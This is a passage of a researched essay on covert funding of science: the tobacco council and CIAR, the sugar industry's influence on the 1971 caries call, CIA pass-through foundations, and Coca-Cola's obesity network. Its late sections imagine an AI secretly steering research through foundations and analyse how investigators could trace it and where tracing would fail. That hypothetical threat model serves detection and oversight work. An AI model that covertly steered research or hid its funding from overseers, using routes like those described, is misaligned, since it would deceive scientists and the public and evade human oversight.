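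The companies also used the grants regardless of what the research found. When Glenn testified, he named prominent institutions that the council had funded and three grantees who had since won Nobel Prizes. One of the three, Baruj Benacerraf, told Science that there was no evidence he had personally received the money, which had gone to members of his department. In 1990 the R.J. Reynolds tobacco company wrote to a school whose fifth-graders had complained about smoking. The company cited the council as a sincere attempt to find out whether smoking did any harm, and told the school that scientists did not know what caused the diseases in question.

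A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded in 1994 that the council had exploited its grantees' reputations without directly interfering in their research. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. The board probably judged applications on their merits, but the companies still got a research programme that mostly did not study cigarettes and that they could cite in public.

### Two sets of grants at one institute

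Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, as evidence grew that second-hand smoke was harmful. They wanted to "expand interest beyond the misplaced emphasis solely on environmental tobacco smoke" (quoted in Tobacco Tactics, *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)*). In 1992 the Center removed tobacco smoke from its mission statement.

A board of scientists reviewed some of the projects the Center funded, and tobacco executives chose others directly, which gave researchers an unusually good comparison. *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compares the two groups. According to Bero, the Center awarded $11.2 million to projects that scientists had reviewed from 1989 to 1993, and 70% of these projects concerned pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Over the same period, it awarded $4.0 million to projects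 that executives had chosen, and almost two-thirds of them concerned tobacco smoke.

The executives' projects were also more likely to support the industry's position, and the industry was more likely to cite them when it argued against smoking restrictions. Most of them measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on health, which suited the companies' argument that the amounts were too small to matter. Witnesses presented data from two of the projects at hearings on workplace air and from a third at a congressional hearing on smoking in aircraft. Barnes and Bero inferred that the executives wanted evidence for hearings and lawsuits, and that the reviewed projects may have helped the Center's credibility and drawn attention to other pollutants.

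Because both groups had the same funder, the source of the money can't explain the difference between them. The comparison doesn't prove the executives' motives, since a tobacco company might have an honest interest in tobacco smoke. But the Center's founding aim and the change to its mission fit Barnes and Bero's explanation well.

A study funded by the Center found that good ventilation could keep air clean in buildings where people smoked moderately, and witnesses cited it before several government agencies. Congressional investigators later found that someone had altered and fabricated data. The formal models assume that every scientist is honest, but that assumption did not always hold for research funded through the tobacco companies' conduits.

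Internal papers have since supplied more evidence of motive. Miller and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, found a draft the Center had prepared for a 1997 workshop on asthma and allergies. One reason it gave for funding the subject was that some investigators were trying to show that tobacco smoke caused asthma. Miller and Vijayaraghavan also classified the results of 14 of the Center's projects on smoke in the home, and judged 13 favourable to the industry and one neutral. But they counted a study as favourable if it emphasised household allergens over smoke as a cause of asthma. Dust mites and cockroaches do trigger asthma, so some of those 13 studies may have been accurate.

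Documents have also revealed who was behind particular studies. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reports that R.J. Reynolds was heavily involved in designing and running a large study of exposure to smoke at work, and that none of the publications clearly disclosed this. In Japan, an industry law firm managed a study meant to cast doubt on earlier evidence that smokers' wives had higher rates of lung cancer. The companies considered using the Center as "a cover" but paid for the study directly. The 1995 paper acknowledged financial support from tobacco companies but named only one author, an industry consultant. When researchers used internal documents to describe the project in 2002, a Japanese scientist who had worked on it learned that the consultant had published it. He still had the original data, and Bero reports that the full data changed the paper's conclusion.

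### The 1998 settlement and what came after

Lawsuits ended both organisations. In May 1998 the tobacco companies reached a settlement with the state of Minnesota and a health insurer, which required them to dissolve the council. The council stopped making new grants, paid out existing ones early and formally dissolved on 6 November. Later that month the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states, and that agreement closed the Center.

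The settlements made millions of documents public. The council alone put more than 1.6 million pages on a website, and the University of California, San Francisco now holds over 14 million industry documents. Some companies resisted even after they had lost. *Long-concealed British tobacco industry documents released online* (Ravven, 2004) describes how the university published a million pages from British American Tobacco after many obstructions and delays.

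Tobacco companies soon found other ways to fund scientists. *Tobacco in Australia* lists three successors: the Institute for Science and Health, the Life Sciences Research Office and the Philip Morris External Research Program. *Old ways, new means* reports that the first two played down or concealed their close involvement with the industry. Philip Morris started its own programme in 2000 with outside reviewers, a science advisory board and an anonymous internal committee that approved grants. Three of the six advisers had earlier ties to the Center, so outsiders could see the link fairly easily.

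### Sugar and the National Caries Program

In 1954 the tobacco companies hired Robert Hockett for their first research staff. He had been the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, a sugar industry trade body that had funded research since 1943. He was still at the tobacco council when McAllister arrived in 1983.

*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) describes how the foundation approached a government program against tooth decay, or dental caries. The National Institute of Dental Research, a US federal agency, began planning the National Caries Program in 1966 and hoped to eradicate decay within about ten years. The institute's scientists had identified a species of bacteria that uses sucrose, or table sugar, to make dextrans, sticky substances that help the bacteria cling to teeth. One of the scientists, Robert Stephan,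 was also developing an animal test that could rank foods by how much decay they caused, and sugary foods were likely to rank high.

The foundation did not deny that sugar damaged teeth. In its 1950 annual report, it said it wanted to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". Between 1967 and 1970 it contributed $12,000 to Project 269, a British study to develop an enzyme to break up dextrans and a vaccine against decay. Chocolate and confectionery companies paid for most of the project, which cost $120,000 a year. The dental institute had already tried both. The enzyme had shown some promise in rodents, but a vaccine had failed in hamsters. In 1968 a Canadian newspaper wrote about the project's laboratory monkeys and mentioned a charitable foundation that had paid for their building, but not the sugar or confectionery companies.

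That year the foundation reorganised as the International Sugar Research Foundation and hired a president, Philip Ross, who had worked at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It also moved its headquarters from New York to Bethesda, Maryland, near the NIH. In June 1969 it invited a British dental scientist, Neil Jenkins, to review the possible treatments. Jenkins was sceptical about both the enzyme and the vaccine, and regarded fluoride in drinking water as the only well-established measure that did not depend on patients' cooperation. The foundation continued to promote the enzyme and the vaccine.

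In October 1969 a government steering committee met to choose the programme's priorities. The same month, the foundation convened its own expert panel on tooth decay. Eight of the committee's nine members, including the director of the dental institute, also sat on the panel. The only one who did not was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had helped to show that sucrose contributed most to one common kind of decay. Late that year the foundation sent the government a report, *Dental Caries Research—1969*, that recommended ways to make sugar less harmful and played down eating less of it.

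President Nixon endorsed the programme in February 1970. The foundation then told its advisers that the link between sugar and decay might soon become "a purely academic issue". In early 1971 the dental institute published its first call for research, which set its priorities for years.

### Comparing the two texts line by line

To measure the foundation's influence, Kearns and colleagues typed its report and the government call in the same format and compared them line by line. They classed each line as verbatim, paraphrased or different, counting it as paraphrased if it shared some words and had the same overall meaning. They found that 78% of the foundation's report had gone into the call. Of the 274 lines in the call that described research priorities, 110, or 40%, came from the foundation's text. About 37 of these were verbatim and the rest were paraphrases.

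The call's omissions may matter more than the material it copied. The foundation's panel had recommended studying how much decay different foods caused, but the foundation's summary left this off its list of main approaches. The government committee put the subject off until a workshop in March 1970. Basil Bibby, who sat on both the committee and the foundation's panel, reviewed twelve ways to test foods at the workshop. He wanted a quick test so that parents could be warned about the worst snacks. Nobody at the workshop opposed developing a standard test, but the call published a year later did not include that work.

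Bibby recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved only one or two small grants on food and decay, and that no American research group had enough money to study the subject seriously. The institute finally began work on a standard test in 1977. The next year, another federal agency proposed limits on advertising harmful foods to children. Industry lobbying was a major reason the proposal failed, and the lack of an accepted test was another. The enzyme had failed in human trials by 1976. Fluoride treatments and sealants did help, and decay among children fell by more than 30% in the 1970s. But 64% of children still had some decay in 1980.

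It is harder to show that the foundation changed the government's mind. In September 1969, before the foundation sent its report, a senior scientist at the dental institute said that cutting sugar consumption was not practical as a public health measure. The government committee was already considering most of the same treatments in October. So officials may have borrowed the foundation's wording because they agreed with it, and some of the shared text could come from a common source. But the foundation had been courting these officials since 1968, so it may already have influenced their views by 1969.

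Kearns and colleagues say it is unclear why the institute thought that reducing sugar was impractical. They had papers from only one trade association and could not interview the people involved. Confectionery, drug and food companies also had an interest in the programme, and their files might change this account. There is strong evidence that an industry text shaped the call, but weaker evidence that the programme would have had different priorities without it.

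Officials knew who was advising them because the foundation dealt with them under its own name. But scientists who read the call had no way to tell that much of it followed an industry report.

Cristin Kearns found the evidence in 2010 by searching Google for the foundation's name and the word "archives". The search led to an inventory of the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who advised the foundation from 1959 until his death in 1971. The University of Illinois had kept his files, which included 319 relevant documents totaling 1,551 pages.

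### How long exposure took

The table gives the time between each act and the first detailed public account based on internal papers.

| What the papers revealed | When it happened | When it became public | Gap | How the papers came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tobacco council's origins in public relations | 1954 | 1992 | 38 years | A smoker's lawsuit |
| Lawyers' control of special projects | From 1966 | 1992, with more detail in 1995 | 26 to 29 years | The same lawsuit, then a leak, Congress and private papers |
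| The Center's reasons for funding asthma research | 1997 | 2022 | 25 years | Releases after lawsuits |
| The sugar industry's part in the caries call | 1969 to 1971 | 2015 | 44 to 46 years | An adviser's archive and a web search |

Exposure can be faster. Barnes and Bero published their comparison eight years after the Center opened, while it was still making grants. Researchers explained the Japanese study seven years after its publication because the settlements had opened the companies' files by then. But releasing documents doesn't mean anyone will read the important ones. Miller and Vijayaraghavan's search returned 3,000 documents, of which 30 were useful.

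Nobody knows what fraction of real cases this method finds. Bero points out that most industries have never had to release their internal documents.

### If the principal were an AI

If an AI funded scientists through a foundation, the foundation's grant officers and lawyers would still write to one another, and any of them could leak documents. Advisers might leave their papers to a university, as Adams did. Those papers could show that someone outside the foundation was choosing projects or overruling its reviewers. If the foundation had a separate route for favoured projects, investigators could repeat Barnes and Bero's comparison without knowing an AI was involved.

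But the papers might not contain the reason for the choices. Pepples wrote down what the special projects were for because he was explaining them to another executive. An AI might not have to explain its aims to anyone, and everyone at the foundation could be as sincere as the tobacco council's advisory board. A grant officer who believed the foundation's stated mission would have no secret to leak. The best evidence of purpose might then be in the AI's own logs, if anyone had kept them.

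Lawsuits would be harder to start than they were against tobacco companies. Smokers knew they were ill and which companies had sold them cigarettes, but people harmed by a steered research agenda would mostly suffer because studies were never done, and they might never connect that with a foundation's grants. Children with tooth decay did not sue the sugar industry over the 1971 call. Even if someone discovered an odd pattern of awards, they would still need a legal claim, and funding sound research on a peculiar choice of topics is generally lawful.

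An AI system is also neither a person nor a company, so a plaintiff would probably have to sue the foundation, the AI's developer or the organisation running it. A court could order them to hand over emails, contracts, payment records and any logs they held. American courts can also demand documents from organisations not being sued. These records might be enough if the developer had known about the scheme or had kept detailed records of what its system did. If the developer had also been deceived, its executives' emails would contain nothing like the Pepples memo. The tobacco plaintiffs sought the principal's own files, but the only files an AI has might be those other people kept for it.

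The sugar case is a better guide to an AI that advises a funder. If the funder kept the AI's drafts, investigators could compare them with the published call, as Kearns and colleagues did in the sugar case. Overlap would prove little, because the funder had asked the AI for the text. Investigators would learn more by looking for a topic that human experts had recommended but the AI's summary of their advice omitted, as the foundation's summary omitted the food test. For that, the funder would also have to keep the experts' original recommendations.

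Delay could be the most serious weakness. If an AI began steering a field in 2026 and exposure took as long as it did in the cases in the table, the public would find out between 2051 and 2072. AI could read millions of documents much faster than Miller and Vijayaraghavan did, but investigators would still have to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or an archive to provide them.

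## How financial records exposed the CIA's pass-through foundations

Investigators can sometimes trace hidden funding through public records, without waiting for a leak, a lawsuit or an archive. Charities report their finances to the tax authorities every year, and anyone can read parts of those reports. In the 1960s American reporters used these reports to uncover a network of foundations through which the Central Intelligence Agency secretly paid student groups, unions, magazines and universities.

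The CIA's network is the best-documented case of anyone passing hidden money through chains of foundations, although the agency had no product to protect and much of the money went to politics rather than science. A Senate committee investigated the network in 1975 and 1976. The agency also produced its own secret account, Warner's *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups* (1999), which became public in 2023 with some passages still blacked out.

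### The triple pass

In the early 1950s, CIA officers sometimes handed over money and said it came from an anonymous donor. The CIA's *Trial and Error*, the funding chapter of Warner's history, explains that the sums soon grew too large for this story to be believable. The agency then set up dummy foundations and also used real ones, which it reached through its leaders' friendships with wealthy families and businessmen in the Northeast.

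Time's *Pandora's Cashbox* described the usual route as a "triple pass". The CIA gave money to a dummy such as the Gotham Foundation or the Beacon Fund, which gave it to a real foundation, which then gave it to an organisation the CIA had picked. This last payment was a pass-through grant, and the real foundation's name made the money look respectable. A CIA study from 1966 noted that membership organisations needed to show their members "genuine, respectable, private sources of income".

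The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the first volume of the Senate investigation's final report, gives the best measure of the network's size. The committee excluded the three largest foundations (Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie) and looked at 700 grants of more than $10,000 that 164 other foundations had made from 1963 to 1966. At least 108 of the grants, about 15%, included CIA money. The share was nearly half among grants for international activities and more than a third among grants in the physical, life and social sciences.

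The committee gave the science figure in a single sentence, without the number of grants behind it or their subjects. The figure counts grants rather than dollars, and it leaves out the government agencies that paid for much of American research. It doesn't show that the CIA funded a third of American science, or that scientists would have studied something else without the money.

The committee described one case in which the CIA clearly helped create a research programme. In 1951 a senior State Department official asked the agency to support a new institute at a major American university to study political, economic and social change around the world. The CIA helped establish the institute and helped fund it for more than ten years.

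### The Human Ecology Fund

The CIA also ran its own research funder. Harold Wolff, a neurologist at Cornell's medical college, founded the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology in New York in 1954. The society gave grants to psychologists, anthropologists and doctors, using money from MK-Ultra, a CIA research programme on interrogation and behaviour control. It became the Human Ecology Fund in 1961 and closed in 1965.

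In the early 1960s the fund gave the well-known psychologist Hans Eysenck $26,030 for work on measuring motivation. It also gave an anthropologist $48,480 to study what determined the behaviour of Chinese people, and spent $40,000 on an artificial intelligence project. According to a 1963 CIA inspection report, the arrangement hid the agency's interest from universities and let scientists publish their findings as usual. Some key researchers knew who was paying, but most did not.

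Raymond Prince, a psychiatrist, was among the researchers who didn't know the CIA was funding them. He received $4,060 to study how Yoruba healers in Nigeria treated mental illness. The CIA hoped to learn about the healers' drugs and to find promising young people who might be useful to it. Prince worked out the agency's interest in his research decades later, with the help of a document it had declassified in 1977.

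Sidney Gottlieb, who ran MK-Ultra, later testified that the fund usually looked for someone already working on a subject that interested the CIA and paid them to continue. Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection describes the same practice by a drug company. Other grants seem to have served the CIA only by making the fund look ordinary. An investigator with only the list of awards would have struggled to see a pattern.

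Accounting records eventually revealed the details. In 1973 the retiring head of the office responsible for MK-Ultra had its files destroyed, and Senate investigators found little in 1975. But the office's budget section had sent its own papers to a records centre in 1970. The CIA said that such papers normally stayed with the project files, so its 1975 searches had skipped the budget section's boxes. An officer found seven of them in 1977, 23 years after Wolff founded the society, while answering requests under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the CIA's *Statement of Director of Central Intelligence* (1977), they gave the agency itself its first detailed view of MK-Ultra's 149 subprojects. The discovery depended on the budget section having stored its papers away from the project files, against normal practice.

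### From a tax audit to eight names

The exposure of the larger network began with two developments in 1957. The Foundation Library Center, a new organisation in New York, began collecting information on America's foundations, partly to help people tell real ones from fronts and tax scams. Late that year the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, introduced Form 990-A, which required tax-exempt organisations to list both the gifts they received and the grants they made.

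The public was supposed to see only the list of grants. But the instructions were confusing, and many accountants attached the list of donors to the public part of the form. IRS clerks often missed the mistake and put both lists in files that anyone could ask to read.

By 1962 friendly IRS officials were warning the CIA that computerised tax records and closer audits would eventually expose its payments. Lawrence Houston, the agency's general counsel, proposed new procedures, but the office that ran the funding network told him he was exaggerating.

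The IRS had already reached the network through an audit to decide whether the J. M. Kaplan Fund, a real New York foundation built on a grape juice fortune, should keep its tax exemption. According to the newspaper report *Fund Called CIA 'Conduit'* (1964), a CIA representative visited the IRS in late 1961 to explain that the agency had been using the fund. The IRS's district office twice recommended that the fund lose its exemption, and the national office overruled it both times. The CIA history adds that the agency kept using the fund for two years after learning of the investigation.

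Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who was investigating tax-exempt foundations, wanted to know why the IRS had been so lenient. On 10 August 1964 an IRS official told him privately about the CIA. A CIA officer then came to see him, left one question unanswered and promised more information, which never arrived. Patman lost patience and announced in a public hearing on 31 August that the CIA had used the Kaplan Fund as a conduit.

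He also named eight other funds that had given the Kaplan Fund almost $1 million between 1961 and 1963. They were the Gotham, Michigan, Andrew Hamilton, Borden, Price, Edsel, Beacon and Kentfield funds. Their contributions ranged from $62,950 to $185,000, and three of them had each given exactly $130,000.

Within hours the subcommittee met officials from both agencies in private and told reporters that it would not pursue the CIA's role. Time recalled in 1967 that the disclosure had made a few headlines and then dropped out of the news. The IRS restricted public access to the files of the Kaplan Fund and the eight others, but newspapers had already printed the names.

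CIA staff then contacted the real foundations that had taken money from the eight funds, and learned how many had misfiled their forms. In November 1965 one officer looked at some of these forms. They listed gifts from the eight funds in a way that suggested the foundations were conduits, and any reporter who read them could have drawn the same conclusion.

### Equal sums in and out

Group Research, a private Washington organisation backed by leaders of the car workers' union, traced the names Patman had given through public files. The Nation published some of its findings in May 1966.

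Ramparts, a left-wing magazine, had a tip from inside one of the CIA's client organisations, the National Student Association. In March 1966 the association's president, Philip Sherburne, had told his fundraiser, Michael Wood, about the CIA's support. According to the CIA history, Wood had been threatening to resign because nobody would give him full authority over fundraising, and Sherburne wanted him to understand why. Wood lost his job later that year. He then wrote Ramparts a letter, which was 50 pages long according to Time.

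Before Wood suspected anything, members of a rival group, Students for a Democratic Society, had read the association's annual reports and said publicly that it must be taking secret government money. They had no proof, and Ramparts needed some before it could print Wood's story.

The magazine hired researchers around the country, several of them students. Kramer's 1967 Harvard Crimson article, *NSA's 15-Year Lie Was Finally Too Much*, reports that three of them at Harvard traced as much as $80,000 a year from the Independence Foundation of Boston to the student association. The foundation shared an address with the J. Frederick Brown Foundation. Four of Patman's eight funds had paid these two foundations, and both foundations had given money to the student association and to the American Friends of the Middle East, which people already suspected of taking CIA money.

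Matching amounts were the best clue. In 1964 the Price Fund, one of Patman's eight, gave $6,000 to the Sidney and Esther Rabb Charitable Foundation. The same year the Rabb Foundation gave the student association $6,000 to pay off a debt. The Rabb Foundation also received $15,000 from the Independence Foundation and soon afterwards gave $15,000 to the Farfield Foundation, which funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anti-communist cultural organisation. A family foundation with its own priorities would not normally pass on the exact amount it had just received on two occasions, both times to groups with rumoured ties to the same agency.

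The researchers could follow the payments back to a set of paper foundations run from law offices, but the files didn't show who paid those foundations. Patman learned of the CIA link from the IRS, and Ramparts learned of it from Wood. On 14 February 1967 the State Department confirmed a statement by the student association's leaders that the CIA had supported the group since the early 1950s.

### Why one fund endangered the rest

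The CIA history reports that dozens of journalists then followed the same leads and, in less than a week, exposed the agency's secret support for dozens of academic, labour and cultural organisations. CounterPunch's *The CIA Book Publishing Operations* (2020) describes these later stories as more significant than the original one. They came so quickly because the CIA had repeatedly used the same dummy funds and foundations.

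Suppose, for example, that eight dummy funds each pay five of 20 real foundations, and each foundation receives money from two of the funds. An investigator who knows about one fund can find its five foundations, and each foundation's donor list includes one more dummy fund. If those five additional funds are all different, the investigator now knows six of the eight, which lead to at least 15 of the 20 foundations. The foundations' grant lists then lead to the organisations at the end of the chain.

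An internal CIA study reached much the same conclusion in October 1966. It warned that the public record contained far more damaging information than anyone at the agency had realised, and that this information was easier to find than they had thought. The grants were conspicuously large and heavily concentrated in the small field of international activities. New dummy funds would not have solved the problem, because Patman's disclosure had already made the projects that needed the money suspect.

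Warner concludes that the CIA could not give its clients donors they could name without also giving investigators somewhere to look. The clients needed such donors because an organisation with a large budget and no visible income attracts questions.

### Searching a graph of payments

An investigator can now use a computer to do what the Harvard students did by hand. Each organisation is a point on a graph, and each payment is an arrow from payer to recipient, labelled with its amount and date. The search begins with organisations that pay out almost exactly what they have just received.

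If an organisation receives *a* dollars and later pays out *b* dollars, the relative difference is |*a* − *b*| / *a*. The investigator might flag every pair of payments less than a year apart whose relative difference is below 0.05. For both of the Rabb Foundation's pairs, the difference is zero. Comparing single payments works better than comparing yearly totals, because a real foundation also gives away its own money, and a $6,000 payment would be hard to notice in its total.

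Some gifts and grants will match by chance. A foundation that receives ten gifts and makes 40 grants in a year has 400 possible pairs. If 1% of them match by chance, that is about four false matches. The real number could be higher, because donors often give round amounts, so a single match at $10,000 is weak evidence. Several matches involving gifts from the same payer, or one match on an unusual amount such as $62,950, would be much stronger.

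The investigator then checks whether flagged organisations share an address, an officer or a lawyer. Grouping the two Boston foundations together, for example, shows that four of Patman's funds sent money to a single office. Finally, the investigator checks for concentration in a research field by comparing a group of funders' share of the grants on one topic with their share of all grants. CIA funding, for example, was involved in about 15% of the grants that the Senate committee counted but nearly half of those for international activities.

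None of these checks is reliable alone. Suppose 20 of 10,000 organisations that pass on grants are conduits for a hidden principal. Suppose also that the search for matching payments finds 80% of the conduits, each further check catches half of the conduits still on the list, and every check wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary organisations it examines.

| Checks that flag the organisation | Conduits | Ordinary organisations | Share of flags that are correct |
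|---|---|---|---|
| Matching payments | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| Matching payments and a shared address or officer | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Both of these and concentration in a small field | 4 | 1 | 76% |

Requiring all three produces a short list that is mostly right but misses 16 of the 20 conduits. The table's figures are also too optimistic, because they assume the errors are independent. A charity and its sister organisation often share an office, work in the same small field and send each other money, so an innocent pair could easily fail every check.

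Patman's eight names were valuable because reporters could start from funds with a known link to the CIA and look only at the organisations that had dealt with them, rather than search every foundation in America for odd payments.

### Honest intermediaries and false accusations

Many legitimate organisations exist to pass money on. A search for matching payments might flag CRANE (the British cybersecurity network), a community foundation, or a charity that handles the accounts of projects too small to register on their own. An investigator can clear most of them by checking whether they tell recipients and the public where the money came from, as CRANE does.

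The real foundations in the CIA's network are harder to judge because they also made grants of their own. Once reporters identified such a foundation, all its grantees came under suspicion. Time's list of organisations that had received money from apparent CIA conduits included the Harvard Law School Fund, the National Council of Churches and an evangelical crusade. Some of these groups may have received ordinary charity from a foundation that helped the CIA with something else.

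The Texas Observer (1967) handled this problem fairly well. It reported that the Hobby Foundation of Houston, one of nine Texas foundations that the press had listed as conduits, had given $75,000 to the American Friends of the Middle East in 1964. The foundation had also given $150,000 to two other international bodies, but the newspaper said that nobody had yet connected those two with the CIA.

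Others made accusations less carefully. According to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, one newspaper story accused a symphony orchestra of taking CIA money for a foreign tour, and soon no private group with international activities could feel safe from suspicion. In March 1967 a newspaper column, *Don Maclean* (1967), repeated another magazine's suggestion that Ramparts itself had indirectly received CIA money, but admitted that this remained to be seen.

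Tracing also can't show what the money changed. The Senate committee found that in some cases the CIA had little control over the groups it funded and mainly helped them do what they already wanted. Warner thinks the agency had more influence than that, at least over the three organisations he studied. He argues that even a subsidy to an existing group tends to bring its interests closer to the sponsor's.

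### What the records show now

In March 1967 Ryan, a New York congressman, proposed in *Control of the CIA* (1967) that every tax-exempt organisation should publish the sources of all its income each year, and that the CIA should be banned from funding such organisations. American law today requires only part of that disclosure.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, must now publicly name their larger donors. A reporter today could see a gift like the Price Fund's $6,000 to the Rabb Foundation without relying on an accountant's mistake. Public charities, which raise money more widely, must list most of their larger grants to American organisations. They also give the IRS the names of their main donors, but the IRS removes these from the public version of the filing. An investigator can therefore usually see where a public charity's money goes but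 not who supplied it.

Searching charities' tax returns is much easier than it was in 1966, because the IRS now publishes electronically filed returns in machine-readable form. But a charity has four and a half months after its financial year ends to file and can get six more, so a payment made in January might not appear for almost two years. That is a long delay for anyone who hopes to intervene, but much shorter than the decades it took for internal papers to reveal what the tobacco and sugar industries had done.

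Donor-advised funds are a bigger obstacle. A donor gives money to a public charity that manages many such accounts, gets the tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the charity should send the money. The charity reports each grant as its own and doesn't have to say whose account it came from. With thousands of payments going in and out, outsiders can't match grants to donations without the donors' names. People use these funds for ordinary reasons, including convenience and modesty, so a grant from one is not suspicious in itself.

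The sociologist Robert Brulle ran into this problem when he studied the funding of American organisations that opposed action on climate change. His *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014) used tax returns and a database from the Foundation Center (formerly the Foundation Library Center) to identify 140 foundations that supported 91 of these organisations between 2003 and 2010. Over that period, the share of traceable money that came through Donors Trust and a sister organisation, which manage donor-advised funds, rose from a few per cent to about a quarter. Meanwhile, the ExxonMobil Foundation stopped making traceable grants to these groups.

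The timing suggests that some donors had moved to an anonymous route, but the records can't show whether ExxonMobil was one of them. Brulle also traced only about 7% of the organisations' income to foundations, an average of $64 million a year out of just over $900 million. Some newspapers reported the $900 million as if it were all spent on opposing climate policy, although many of the organisations also worked on other subjects. Most were advocacy groups, think tanks and trade associations rather than research funders, but a scientist's grant could come through a donor-advised fund in the same way.

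If the donor is a company, the investigator also needs to know who owns it. A law that Congress passed in 2021 would have required most small American companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, in a register open to law enforcement but not to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States and kept the requirement only for foreign companies that register to do business there. Britain, by contrast, has published the names of people who control its companies since 2016, and in November 2025 it began requiring those people to prove their identities. How far an investigator can trace the money may therefore depend on where the company is registered.

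### Where an AI's payment trail would end

AI agents can already make payments. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard introduced systems that let an agent pay with a person's card, and Google published a payment protocol in which the customer signs a digital mandate that limits what the agent may buy. These systems link each payment to a human account holder and record what that person authorised.

Cryptocurrency has looser controls because software can create a wallet and hold its key without a bank's approval. In 2025 the exchange Coinbase released a tool that lets AI agents pay for online services in digital dollars. Most such payments appear on a public ledger that shows amounts and times but no names. An investigator could search this ledger for matching sums, as Ramparts searched tax forms. To turn the money into dollars in a bank account, someone would normally have to use a company that checks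 its customers' identities.

Scientists rarely receive grants directly from a wallet, however. A university usually signs an agreement with a named organisation, and such an organisation is hard to run without people. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human. The IRS asks an organisation applying for a tax number to name a responsible individual, and an officer must sign a charity's annual return under penalty of perjury. Banks generally must identify the people who own or control a company before opening an account for it.

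The law leaves some room for software to make an organisation's decisions. Since 2021 Wyoming has allowed a type of company that software can manage, and some legal scholars argue that ordinary company agreements could give a program similar control. A person still has to file the papers and deal with the bank, so an AI funding research through a foundation in 2026 would almost certainly need human signatures, although the people who signed might not know what they were helping it to do.

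Tracing would therefore probably stop at a person or a shell company. It stopped at roughly the same point in 1967, when reporters reached the paper foundations but needed Patman, Wood and the State Department to tell them who was behind the foundations. There might be no equivalent of Wood to expose an AI if the person who signed the cheques knew as little as Prince did.

Finding that person would still be very useful, because investigators could ask who chose the recipients and who drafted the instructions. A bank could freeze the account in the meantime. Investigators might not be able to identify the AI from the financial trail, but they would know whose computers to examine.

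An AI's funding scheme would probably leave less of the kind of evidence that exposed the CIA's in the 1960s. Warner blames the collapse partly on an overworked office with too few people to manage the CIA's payments, and an AI could easily keep track of thousands of small grants. But the foundations' accountants and the IRS's clerks, whom the CIA didn't control, misfiled the forms, and an AI would also depend on other people's paperwork.

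Payment records would help least if the AI only advised a wealthy donor who gave in her own name. An investigator who traced the grants would correctly conclude that the money was hers.

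## What disclosure rules and records requests caught

Tax filings can show that a foundation paid a university, but not what their staff discussed. Other evidence comes from the scientists and universities that receive the money. Most medical journals ask authors who funded their work and whether they have any disclosable tie, which is a link to a company that the journal requires authors, editors or reviewers to declare. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public university or agency for its emails and contracts. Declarations work only if scientists know who paid them and are willing to say so. Records requests need no help from the funder, and in the 2010s they exposed two industry projects within five years, whereas the tobacco and sugar industries' projects took decades to expose.

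### Coca-Cola and the Global Energy Balance Network

The Global Energy Balance Network was a group of obesity researchers that started with $1.5 million from Coca-Cola. Its president was James Hill of the University of Colorado, and its vice-presidents included Steven Blair of the University of South Carolina. "Energy balance" is the relation between the calories people consume and those they burn, and hardly anyone disputes that both matter. But in a video announcing the network, Blair complained that the media kept blaming fast food and sugary drinks, and said there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that these were the cause of obesity. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Coke Funds Scientists Who Shift Blame for Obesity Away From Bad Diets* (2015) quotes his remarks from the New York Times.

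The network's leaders expected that they would eventually have to name Coca-Cola as a funder. In February 2015 Yoni Freedhoff, an obesity doctor in Ottawa, asked who was funding them. John Peters, another vice-president, told colleagues that they would have to disclose the money "at some point" but would prefer to find other funders first. He also asked a university fundraiser whether any policy would let them name the company without saying how much it had given. Neither Coca-Cola nor the universities had posted the funding agreement on their websites, and the universities released it only in response to freedom-of-information requests.

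The New York Times reported the funding on 9 August 2015 and also found that Coca-Cola had registered the network's website. The company's chief technical officer called the story inaccurate, according to *Coca-Cola’s promotion of activity* (Nestle, 2015). Its chief executive, Muhtar Kent, was more conciliatory. *Coca-Cola responds to criticism over research funding* (Groden, 2015) reports that, in a newspaper article later that month, he described himself as "disappointed".

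The network's website said Coca-Cola had given an "unrestricted gift" and had "no input" into its activities, but emails the Associated Press obtained through a records request contradicted this. The company had helped choose the network's leaders, edited its mission statement and suggested articles for the website, according to CBS News' *Emails reveal Coke's role in anti-obesity group*. Hill had told an executive that he wanted to help Coca-Cola avoid "the image of being a problem in peoples' lives". Kent now conceded that there had not been enough transparency. The University of Colorado returned its $1 million, while the University of South Carolina kept its $500,000. Food Dive reported that the network disbanded on 30 November.

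The best evidence that the network was intended to distract is a proposal for it that Rhona Applebaum, Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, emailed to a few academics in July 2014. US Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the food industry, obtained the proposal through a state records request. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) quotes the proposal's description of a "growing war" over obesity between public health researchers and private industry. The science of energy balance would be a weapon in this war. The network would serve as an "honest broker", connect funders with researchers who took the energy-balance approach, and promote practices that were effective for "both policy and profit".

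In other emails, Applebaum told Hill early on that openness about working with industry was "non-negotiable", and wrote in March 2014 that Coca-Cola needed to be "hands-off" so that the network could become independent. The company also seems to have practised industrial selection, looking for researchers who already held convenient views rather than pressing anyone to change their mind. But it was still steering, because people who read the website could not have known that the company had helped to design the network, or why.

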